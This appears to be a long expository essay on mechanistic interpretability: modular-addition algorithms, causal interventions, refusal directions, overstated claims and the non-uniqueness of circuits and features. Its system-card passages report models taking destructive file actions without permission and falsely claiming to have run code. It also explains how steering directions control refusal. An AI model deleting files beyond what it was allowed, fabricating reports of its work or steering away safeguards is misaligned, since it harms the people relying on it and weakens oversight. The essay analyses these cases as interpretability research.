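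Unlike the Clock, the Pizza method works poorly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With a prime such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. In the modulo-7 example, a single Clock circle gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both 5 + 4 and 3 + 6. A Pizza circle gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 3 + 6. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one are closer together on another.

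Both kinds of network got every answer right, but the pattern in their scores could reveal which algorithm they used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is misleading to oppose "mechanistic" to "behavioural" research, because measuring behavioural regularities carefully is part of finding a mechanism. Every mechanism produces some phenomenon, so researchers need a good description of the phenomenon before they can look for its mechanism. They can also use behaviour to choose between possible mechanisms, especially in unusual cases and where performance breaks down. When Zhong and colleagues left their Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

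Zhong's team also found networks that fitted neither description. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. The team left most of these unexplained, so the claim that "networks add by rotating round circles" was too broad even for this one task.

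### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

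The team first expected networks to use exact groups of this kind whenever the modulus had suitable factors. The networks were somewhat biased towards them, but mostly used frequencies that didn't match any factor. The team therefore loosened the hypothesis to say that each neuron responds to numbers close together on its circle. Different frequencies put different numbers close together, and only the correct answer is in a favourable position at every frequency.

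A looser hypothesis is easier to fit to the facts, but this one could still have failed. It predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus should roughly double it. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock, Pizza and simpler networks over a wide range of moduli. They also replaced the first-layer neurons of many networks with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. They say they don't know why networks with one hidden layer use every possible frequency when each number has its own fixed input, but only a few when they can learn how to represent the numbers.

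Several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded one of Zhong's Clock networks and one of the Pizza networks, and examined the input to the first layer of neurons. In both, more than 99% of the variation in that input lay in two dimensions, in the disc shape expected of a Pizza. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the Clock's version of this stage "does not occur naturally in practice". A network that received the two numbers side by side kept their angles separate in four dimensions. The researchers count this arrangement and the disc as the same family, because the disc is a flattened version of it.

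How can a network get the product of two cosines when its neurons start by adding? He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give the most complete answer, for networks with two layers. Suppose that a neuron computes cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ), where φ is an offset that varies from neuron to neuron. It squares this sum, then contributes the result times cos(wc+2φ) to the score for c. (Squaring is a simplification for the proofs. The neurons in their main experiments keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero.) A single neuron's contribution is a poor guide to the answer. But if the offsets are spread evenly round the circle, the unwanted terms cancel, and the average contribution is

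cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b−c))

This expression contains the cosine that Nanda's team found, along with a factor that depends on the difference between a and b, as in the Pizza algorithm. The trained weights that He's team examined have the required arrangement. Each of the 512 neurons used one frequency, its output offset was twice its input offset, and the offsets were spread almost evenly. Their proofs also explain how this arrangement arises. Several frequencies compete within each neuron early in training, and the one with the best starting position becomes dominant.

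Much of the 2023 account has survived. Many networks place numbers on circles, use separate frequencies and combine them so that the score peaks where cos(w(a+b−c)) is largest. In November 2026, *Grokking Can Be Steered* still used this computation as the standard for checking networks trained by other learning rules. The description of the neurons has changed. Nanda's team described the neurons' activations as already containing products of sines and cosines, while the later work traces these products to neurons that add two waves and then transform the sum. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are two separate algorithms is now in doubt, and the answer depends partly on how much detail one includes in "the algorithm".

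Nobody had to retract the measurements behind the first account, and the corrections came from testing the account on more networks and examining its steps more closely. This favours publishing a mechanistic account when the evidence is good, even though parts of it may later need revision. If Nanda's team had reported only that the network answers correctly, other researchers would not have had the Clock to test.

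### From small networks to language models

Language models use similar representations of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They found that the models represent a number by its position on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and also along a line. In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, they ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with those their nine-term formula gave for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the real activations. They conclude that all three models use a form of the Clock. However, they could not isolate the step that turns the representations of a and b into one for a+b, which is the same step where the small-network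 account needed correction.

A later experiment shows that generalizing from the small network can easily lead to error. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for an ordinary sum, and then converting 14 to February. The model also represents the months in a circle, so a reader who knew about modular addition would naturally guess that it finds the answer by moving round that circle.

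They tested this by patching. When they copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14 and never named a month. It sometimes answered 114, apparently because questions about months don't require the model to represent hundreds. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. These neurons work in clusters with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

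The circle of months was therefore a real regularity inside the model, but the model did not use it to add. The idea that a model can add using waves carried over from the small networks, but the particular algorithm did not. The new account also explains some of the model's mistakes by showing where they arise, which a success rate alone could not do. When the model got a question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching showed in 63% of cases that it had computed the correct sum, here 30, but failed to convert it to a month.

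Even this success concerns arithmetic, and the small networks were also easier to study than a language model. Nanda's had roughly 226,000 weights, few enough for a researcher to study matrix by matrix, and the team could run it on every possible input. Nobody can run a language model on every possible input, so an account of one always rests on a sample of prompts. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis had taken a great deal of manual effort on a task with a single circuit. Automated methods such as attribution graphs, which trace how features combine to produce one answer, now let researchers analyze much more of a large model, but they depend on more assumptions.

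Researchers also knew the relevant mathematics in advance, and a closely related task shows why that matters. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, and earlier work suggested that their algorithm was different from the one for addition and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using the wrong kind of frequency analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 3⁴ leaves a remainder of 4. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1, just as 8 does. With the numbers arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies mattered, and the network turned out to be multiplying by adding exponents.

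The success with modular addition supports explanatory optimism, because a network that looked unintelligible turned out to have a simple algorithm. But the discovery depended heavily on number theory that mathematicians already had. Nobody knows of a comparable theory for a task such as deciding whether a request is harmful, and researchers cannot list the possible algorithms beforehand. They may still find a mechanism, but they will have to establish it from experiments on the model they are studying, and the earlier success makes their first description only a little more likely to be right.

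## What an intervention on a network's internals establishes

In most experiments on a language model's internals, researchers change some activations and measure the effect on the output. They disagree about how much this reveals. Joshi and colleagues approach the question using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which sorts causal questions into three rungs. The lowest rung, association, covers whether two things go together. The second, intervention, covers whether changing one changes the other. The highest, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence that answers a question on one rung does not settle a question on a higher one.

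### Three questions about refusal

Their example is refusal, which is what a chatbot does when it declines a request. Let y be whether the model refuses, and h its activations at some layer. There is an association if

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

which means that knowing the activations changes the probability of a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 20% of all prompts, but 90% of those whose activations fall in a certain region. A researcher may then say that refusal can be read from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might register some other property of the prompt that affects both these activations and the refusal.

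For an intervention, the researcher compares p(y) with

p(y | do(h := h̃))

where "do" means that someone has set the activations to h̃, rather than waiting for them to take that value. The difference matters because a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring any. If the refusal rate changes, the researcher may say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. That is not enough to call the layer *the* refusal mechanism, or to expect the same effect on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

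A counterfactual is about a single case. If a jailbreak has worked, for example, we can ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that time. From the answer we can draw a conclusion about that run, but not about other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues think that ordinary activation patching rarely answers counterfactual questions. Pearl's method for answering them is to infer the background conditions from what happened, change one thing, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Patching by itself only makes the change. Requiring the full method seems too strict for activations, because a network's arithmetic is fully known, and a researcher can rerun the prompt with one layer's activations replaced to see what the output would have been. The requirement makes more sense for concepts. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had classed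 the request as harmful, a researcher needs to know which activations amount to classing it as harmful, and what else would have changed along with them.

### Does refusal lie along one direction?

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space mediates refusal. Adding this direction to a model's activations can make it refuse even harmless requests. The claim that only one direction mediates refusal goes beyond what this intervention establishes, and later experiments have not supported it.

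Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from requests for help with crimes to questions too vague to answer. Each direction is the difference between the model's average activations on 32 prompts of that kind and on 32 prompts it should answer. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the angle between two of these directions was typically 53° to 66° (a cosine of 0.6 to 0.4), and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

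Steering along these different directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect. The test set was balanced so that the unaltered model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Each of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates above 90%. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. A direction taken from prompts that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while one taken from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Two other models behaved similarly, with exceptions. In Qwen-7B-Chat, for example, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at about half.

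If eleven researchers had each tried a different one of these directions, each would have had a successful experiment and could have announced the discovery of the refusal direction. But a push strong enough to make a model refuse almost everything doesn't show that the model handles all 11 kinds of refusal in the same way without the push. Joad and colleagues write that they are testing whether the directions are relevant, not establishing that the directions mediate refusal.

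*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more than one direction controls refusal. It finds whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. A cone here contains every combination of a few basic directions in which no coefficient is negative.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of questions that a model can't answer with refusals of requests that it shouldn't fulfil. They assembled 213 sets of four similar prompts, with one prompt for each kind of refusal and an acceptable counterpart to each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best, so they were between 37° and 46° apart. Son and colleagues add that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common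 direction, which they define as the line halfway between the two. These values follow from the angle between the two directions (the cosine of half of 46° is 0.92), so they aren't further evidence.

They also found that the probes transferred better in one direction than the other. A probe trained on safety refusals told the unanswerable questions from their counterparts with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on the unanswerable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

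Harmfulness seems to have its own direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16, an angle of about 81°, between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. So a direction that controls refusal need not be the only one that does, or the one that represents harmfulness.

### From readable to used

These steering and patching experiments are all on the same rung of Pearl's ladder, although interventions can answer quite different questions. Hu and colleagues separate the questions by asking first about the use of information, then what role each component plays, and finally how the roles are organised. Researchers need not take these steps in a fixed order, and may have to return to earlier ones.

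Two of their principles apply at every step. The first is that results depend on the measurement. Patching, for example, can give different answers if researchers change how they corrupt the prompt or score the output. The second is that the unit of explanation is also a hypothesis. Finding interesting neurons doesn't show that the behaviour is organised by neurons, and the same goes for features and circuits.

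Researchers who worked on language in neural networks ran into the problem that a network may not use information that can be read from its activations. The first difficulty was that a probe with enough freedom can learn a labelling from its training examples even if the activations don't represent the property in any helpful way. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore proposed control tasks. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. If the probe does about as well on these labels as on real ones, such as noun or verb, its success on the real ones is poor evidence about the network.

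Son and colleagues used a similar check, comparing their probes with probes trained on shuffled labels. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The probe for what the two kinds of refusal share scored about 0.45 higher than its shuffled version. The probe for what distinguishes them scored only about 0.11 higher, which is much weaker evidence.

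Passing a control of this kind shows that a network's activations encode a property, but not that the network uses it. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that networks encode linguistic properties they don't need for their training task. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing to test whether a model uses a property. They removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations until a linear probe could no longer read it, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was an unreliable guide to how much the model depended on it.

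Amnesic probing is an intervention with the usual problem that deleting one thing may damage another. Researchers therefore need to compare the damage with the damage from deleting random directions, as the team that studied line-breaking did.

### From an effect to a role

Even when a component clearly affects the output, the size of the effect can be misleading. Because each attention head adds its result to a running total, researchers can calculate how much it contributes directly to the score of a given token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token. Researchers replace its activations with some from an unrelated prompt, which removes nearly all of this contribution. The score ought to fall by 0.5 but falls by only 0.2. Later components have made up the difference:

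−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

The fall of 0.2 understates the head's importance, and if the repair had been complete, the head would have seemed irrelevant.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) had described the same thing for whole attention layers. When researchers disabled one, another increased its effect to compensate. This was surprising because models don't lose layers in ordinary use, so using weights to compensate for a lost layer seems wasteful.

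An intervention can also make a component's contribution look larger than it is, because later components sometimes work worse when an ablation gives them input they are not suited to. If the score in the example had fallen by 0.8, the extra 0.3 would have come from this disruption and not from losing the head's own contribution. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in zebra finches. The bird stops singing properly as soon as experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of its brain, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits, so its effect did not reliably show what the region itself does.

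Hu and colleagues want researchers to find a component's role by stating what operation they think it performs, then predicting where an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. The account of line-breaking passed this kind of test, since deleting the character count made predictions worse mainly at line breaks.

Researchers need to combine interventions to work out how the roles are organised. In mice, neurons in both halves of one brain region show activity that predicts the animal's next movement. One half might maintain this activity alone, each half might be able to maintain it and back up the other, or the two might need each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the animal had to move. Together,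 the experiments indicate that each half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have been enough to show alone.

Finally, Hu and colleagues ask what stays the same when the model, its training or the task changes. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components that carried it out changed. An account that names particular attention heads may therefore fail on another model even though a more abstract version still holds.

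By these standards, research on refusal has established more about how certain directions can be used than about their role in the model. Steering shows that these directions can influence whether a model refuses. It is much less clear whether they normally carry the decision to refuse, the tone of the reply or something else, and how they depend on the separate direction for harmfulness.

### A cause whose working is unknown

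An intervention can show that changing something inside a network changes its behavior. This claim is stronger than reporting a correlation but weaker than asserting a mechanism. It identifies a cause without explaining how the cause works, as Newton did with gravity. For example, a researcher can report that adding a direction to a model's activations increases refusals without claiming to know which components respond to the direction or what they compute.

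Researchers can report the effect of intervening on a direction in a network's activations much more often than they can give a full mechanism. Other teams can use that result, and they can check it by repeating the intervention without accepting any theory of what the direction means.

The parallel fails partly because Newton couldn't move the planets. He inferred his force from undisturbed motions, so his claim about gravity described what normally happens. Steering may put a model into a state that no prompt would produce, and the rest of the network may respond to the interference through self-repair. Such an experiment shows what can cause a refusal, which may not be what usually causes one.

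Newton also had a law that gave the force at any distance, whereas no comparable formula relates the strength of steering to the rate of refusal. Joad and colleagues chose strengths by trial, using 100 in Gemma, 15 in Qwen and 2.5 in Llama. The sizes of the models' activations presumably explain part of the difference, but nobody could have calculated the value for Llama from the other two.

Newton had no experiment that would have revealed the cause of gravity, whereas a researcher with a model's weights can nearly always run another experiment. It is honest in both cases to leave the mechanism unstated, but the researcher has less reason to stop looking for it.

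### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of whether researchers claim more than their methods permit. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and placed each claim's method and wording on Pearl's ladder. They classed "is decodable from" as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual, along with claims of necessity or uniqueness.

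Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%) had wording stronger than the method permits. Of these, 76 were one rung too strong, typically because a patching result had become a description of "the circuit". The other 23 were two rungs too strong, as when a paper reports from a probe that a model "encodes" something. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason.

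The figure is less certain than its decimal place implies. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original annotation with human oversight. When seven language models then rated the same claims from fixed instructions, the share they marked as overstated ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 marked 41.9% this time. All seven agreed on how strong the wording was for only about a third of the claims. In a more conservative recount, Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims as overstated because their only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the", which lowered the rate to 47.0%.

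Under the annotators' instructions, "the model encodes X" overstates a probe result by two rungs. But in their closing checklist for researchers, Joshi and colleagues treat the same sentence as a claim of association, which a probe can support. They acknowledge that many people in the field use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from". Much of the measured gap may therefore come from a disagreement about vocabulary.

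They also say that nobody should cite the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One of their examples of strong wording comes from a paper whose results several groups have replicated. The study measures what a reader could take a sentence to mean, and it counts a hedged claim such as "may encode" the same as an unhedged one.

Careful wording is possible. Joshi and colleagues praise the paper on Gemini's misuse probes for describing how well the probes work rather than what the model is doing inside. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) goes further. It withdraws a claim about a model's internals because the evidence was correlational, and gives this as the reason for reporting "behaviour rather than mechanism".

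### A feature labelled "guilt"

Wording matters more when a company uses findings about internals to judge whether its model is safe. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. It describes a training episode in which the model had to delete files as part of a code change. A bug left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering this workaround, a sparse-autoencoder feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction, "which the model internally represents as morally wrong".

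For this episode, Anthropic reports the feature's activation but no experiment that changed it, so the evidence is an association between a feature and a passage of text. The feature's label summarises other passages on which it is active, and it could be active here for several reasons. Anthropic's procedure allows for this, since it discards cases where a feature responds only because the model is reading about a concept or writing fiction. The evidence shows only that a feature usually active on text about guilt was also active when the model planned to empty the files. The worry about training depends on a further assumption, that the model treats the action as wrong in some way that affects its behaviour.

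Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic did test for such an influence. Researchers took records of real coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each record off just before the destructive act and had the model continue from there while they added various directions to its activations. Adding directions for positive emotions made destructive acts more likely, and adding directions for negative emotions made them less likely. Anthropic calls this a "causal effect", and the experiment supports that description.

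In those experiments, features related to breaking rules made the bad behaviour more likely in some contexts and made the model more cautious in others. So without a similar test, nobody can tell from the guilt label whether that feature was restraining the bad behaviour, encouraging it or having no effect.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses the same kind of wording. In a session where it could not run code, an early version of the model wrote two computer opponents for a game, then reported that one of them won decisively "in my runs". Researchers passed the model's activations to a second system that turns them into English, and it produced the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic lists this among cases where a model makes something up and "internally knows it was fabricated".

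The readout may well be accurate. The conversation already showed that no code had run, so it would be unsurprising if the activations carried that information. But an accurate readout doesn't establish that the information played any part in writing the false report. To test that, researchers would have to alter those activations and see whether the model still claimed to have run the games.

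## Whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

Even if researchers ran the missing experiments and every result came out as predicted, the results might still fit more than one account of the mechanism. Underdetermination means that several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence, and those explanations form an equivalence class. The seven ways of calculating orbits that Newton knew nearly formed such a class. Whewell knew of no such rival explanations for any large body of facts, but researchers can now list thousands of them for small neural networks.

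### Two ways to wire a light

Some hall lights have two switches and are on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this function XOR, for "exclusive or". One circuit for it computes whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, and turns on the light if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes whether only the left switch is up and whether only the right one is, and turns on the light if either is true.

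| Switches up | At least one? | Both? | Only the left? | Only the right? | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no | no | off |
| Left | yes | no | yes | no | on |
| Right | yes | no | no | yes | on |
| Both | yes | yes | no | no | off |

Nobody can tell these circuits apart by flipping the switches alone. With both switches up, though, a voltmeter would show that the "at least one" and "both" wires are live and the "only the left" and "only the right" wires are dead. An equivalence class therefore depends on what people can do to the system. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

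Researchers can measure and change anything inside a network, so one might expect them to get the class down to a single explanation.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the evidence can single out one mechanism, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or find a candidate algorithm and then look for where the network implements it. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches, using the standard tests.

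Starting with circuits, they ran every sub-network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to every neuron in a circuit so that the gates agreed with the activations. They found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

Starting with algorithms, they took two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate results. They tested each placement by activation patching, which swaps in the neurons' activations from another input, and checked whether the network's output matched the formula's output after the same swap in its intermediate results. They found 159 placements that matched perfectly, including some for each formula.

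As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

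The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. For one network, Méloux and colleagues list every placement they found. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four fit. Two of the four are the same formula with 0 and 1 swapped at each internal step, and the other two add a redundant step. All four amount to "at least one, but not both", as in the lamp's first circuit, and none matches the lamp's second circuit. So the interventions ruled out an obvious rival algorithm and mainly left open which of several similar neurons holds which result.

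Many of the rival interpretations of a circuit are also closely related. In one circuit from the same network, two first-layer neurons both give a lower output as more inputs come on. If we put a cut-off between the output levels for no inputs and one input, a neuron seems to compute "neither". If we put it between the levels for one input and two, the neuron seems to compute "not both". Of the circuit's 24 interpretations, half give "not both" to the first neuron and "neither" to the second, and half do the reverse. But the cut-offs come from the decision to describe every neuron as a logic gate. Both neurons' outputs fall as inputs come on under all 24 interpretations.

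Some of the 85 circuits may also go unused in the full network. Running a circuit alone shows that it could perform the task, but does not show that the network relies on it.

Even so, some ambiguity is real, and it also occurs in language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied three models with roughly 1 to 2 billion weights. One test question leads from *The Lion King* through its main character, Simba, to the answer, Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when a model is asked only who the main character is. The models then preferred Simba to Scar, and similar swaps worked for most of the other questions.

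Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. Among the questions where the full swap worked, two sets with no neuron in common were often each enough to change the model's preference. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. Two researchers could each find a different one of these sets and publish it as the circuit. A better account is probably that many neurons each shift the answer slightly, since adding up their separate effects predicts most of a group's combined effect.

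### When the mapping does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to particular neurons. Causal abstraction allows much freer matches, because its definition puts no limit on how complicated the mapping between network and algorithm may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the idea is empty. One can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, and the usual patching tests will always agree. The proof assumes that:

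- the possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts do;
- no two inputs give the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption means that every layer retains all the information about the input, so, roughly speaking, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and return them as if the network had computed them. When a researcher changes one of the variables, the third assumption guarantees that some activations give the required output, and the mapping can supply them. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, which epicycles also allowed.

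Sutter and colleagues also tried it on Pythia, a family of language models, in versions with 31 million to 410 million weights. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. They trained a flexible mapping between this variable and the activations of a middle layer, and it matched perfectly even in models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so they don't do it by this algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover them, because it assumes a network that performs the task.

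The match failed on a stricter test, in which the prompts contained only names absent from the mapping's training data. New prompts with familiar names had not revealed the problem.

The usual precaution is to allow only linear mappings, which look for each variable along straight directions in activation space. In the 410-million-weight model, a linear mapping came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, as one would hope of a correct account. But this restriction is itself a hypothesis about how networks store information. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, non-linear mappings found the intermediate results equally well in every layer, while linear mappings found them much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. To decide which finding to believe, a researcher would already need to know how the third layer stores its results. Sutter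 and colleagues lean somewhat towards the linear hypothesis but admit that they can't formally justify it.

Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Features that depend on the training run

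The problem arises earlier with sparse autoencoders, because they supply the features from which researchers build many circuits. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether these features form a canonical set, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of features that cannot be split into smaller parts.

One study compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The smaller ones lacked some of the features found in the larger ones. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but an autoencoder with 768 had nothing similar.

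The larger autoencoders combined features that the smaller ones kept separate. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might learn six features, and a larger one nine, one for each coloured shape. Training penalises every active feature, so it favours the nine, which represent a blue square with one feature instead of two. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of a large one, it split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, and words starting with a capital E. They concluded that no single size gives the true units and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

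Even at a fixed size, the features depend on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs with different starting points.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and different only in its starting weights. They counted two features as the same if the angle between them was at most about 46°. About half the features turned up in at least 95% of the other runs, while about a tenth were unstable, turning up in 5% or fewer. Ten times as much training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

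The unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than the stable ones did. Individually they rarely reappeared, but they weren't random, since together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. Similarly, we can locate any point on a map by how far north and east it is, or by how far north-east and north-west, and the plane is the same in both cases.

To test whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 nearly every time, but the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

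Reporting the subspace is therefore safer than reporting the individual feature, but also vaguer. In GPT-2, the unstable features effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing that something lies in their subspace narrows it down very little.

Stability is informative up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, while software for labelling features still produced plausible descriptions. But an older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features in the trained model, even though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. A method can give the same answer every time because of how it works, even when there are other good answers.

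### Claiming only what the rivals share

A researcher facing several explanations can choose to assert only what they have in common. Joshi and colleagues favour this approach, treating a result as a statement about the structure that the evidence always recovers and leaving open what entities exist. For the XOR circuit, the researcher would report that two neurons' outputs fall as inputs turn on, and leave out the logic gates. For modular addition, the researcher would report the cosine that peaks at the right answer, which the Clock and Pizza algorithms share. The history of the ether suggested the same approach.

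But the common part may contain too little to be useful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components, such as whole MLPs, with circuits made of single neurons. The large-component circuits were consistent across examples of a task, but they contained mostly the same MLPs whatever the task was. The neuron circuits differed between tasks, as one would want, but also between examples of the same task. A researcher who moves to the coarser description therefore gets more agreement but loses most of what was specific to the behaviour.

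One also has to check whether the rival circuits are equivalent, because if they are, it hardly matters which one a search returns. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) discusses that finding, but it also measured how its own varying circuits functioned and found that they were not interchangeable.

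### Experiments on which the rivals disagree

Researchers can also shrink the class by finding an experiment for which its members predict different results. Yavuz did this with 12 neurons in a small Qwen model. Setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons might have carried information about the particular city, or they might have supplied a steady signal that the model needs regardless of the question. Yavuz therefore replaced their activations with those from questions about other cities. The model's preference hardly changed, which favours the steady signal.

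He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many trials such experiments need. If α is the acceptable chance of asserting a false claim, then

average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D

where D is the information that each trial provides, on average, for distinguishing the network from the most similar one in which the claim is false. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough.

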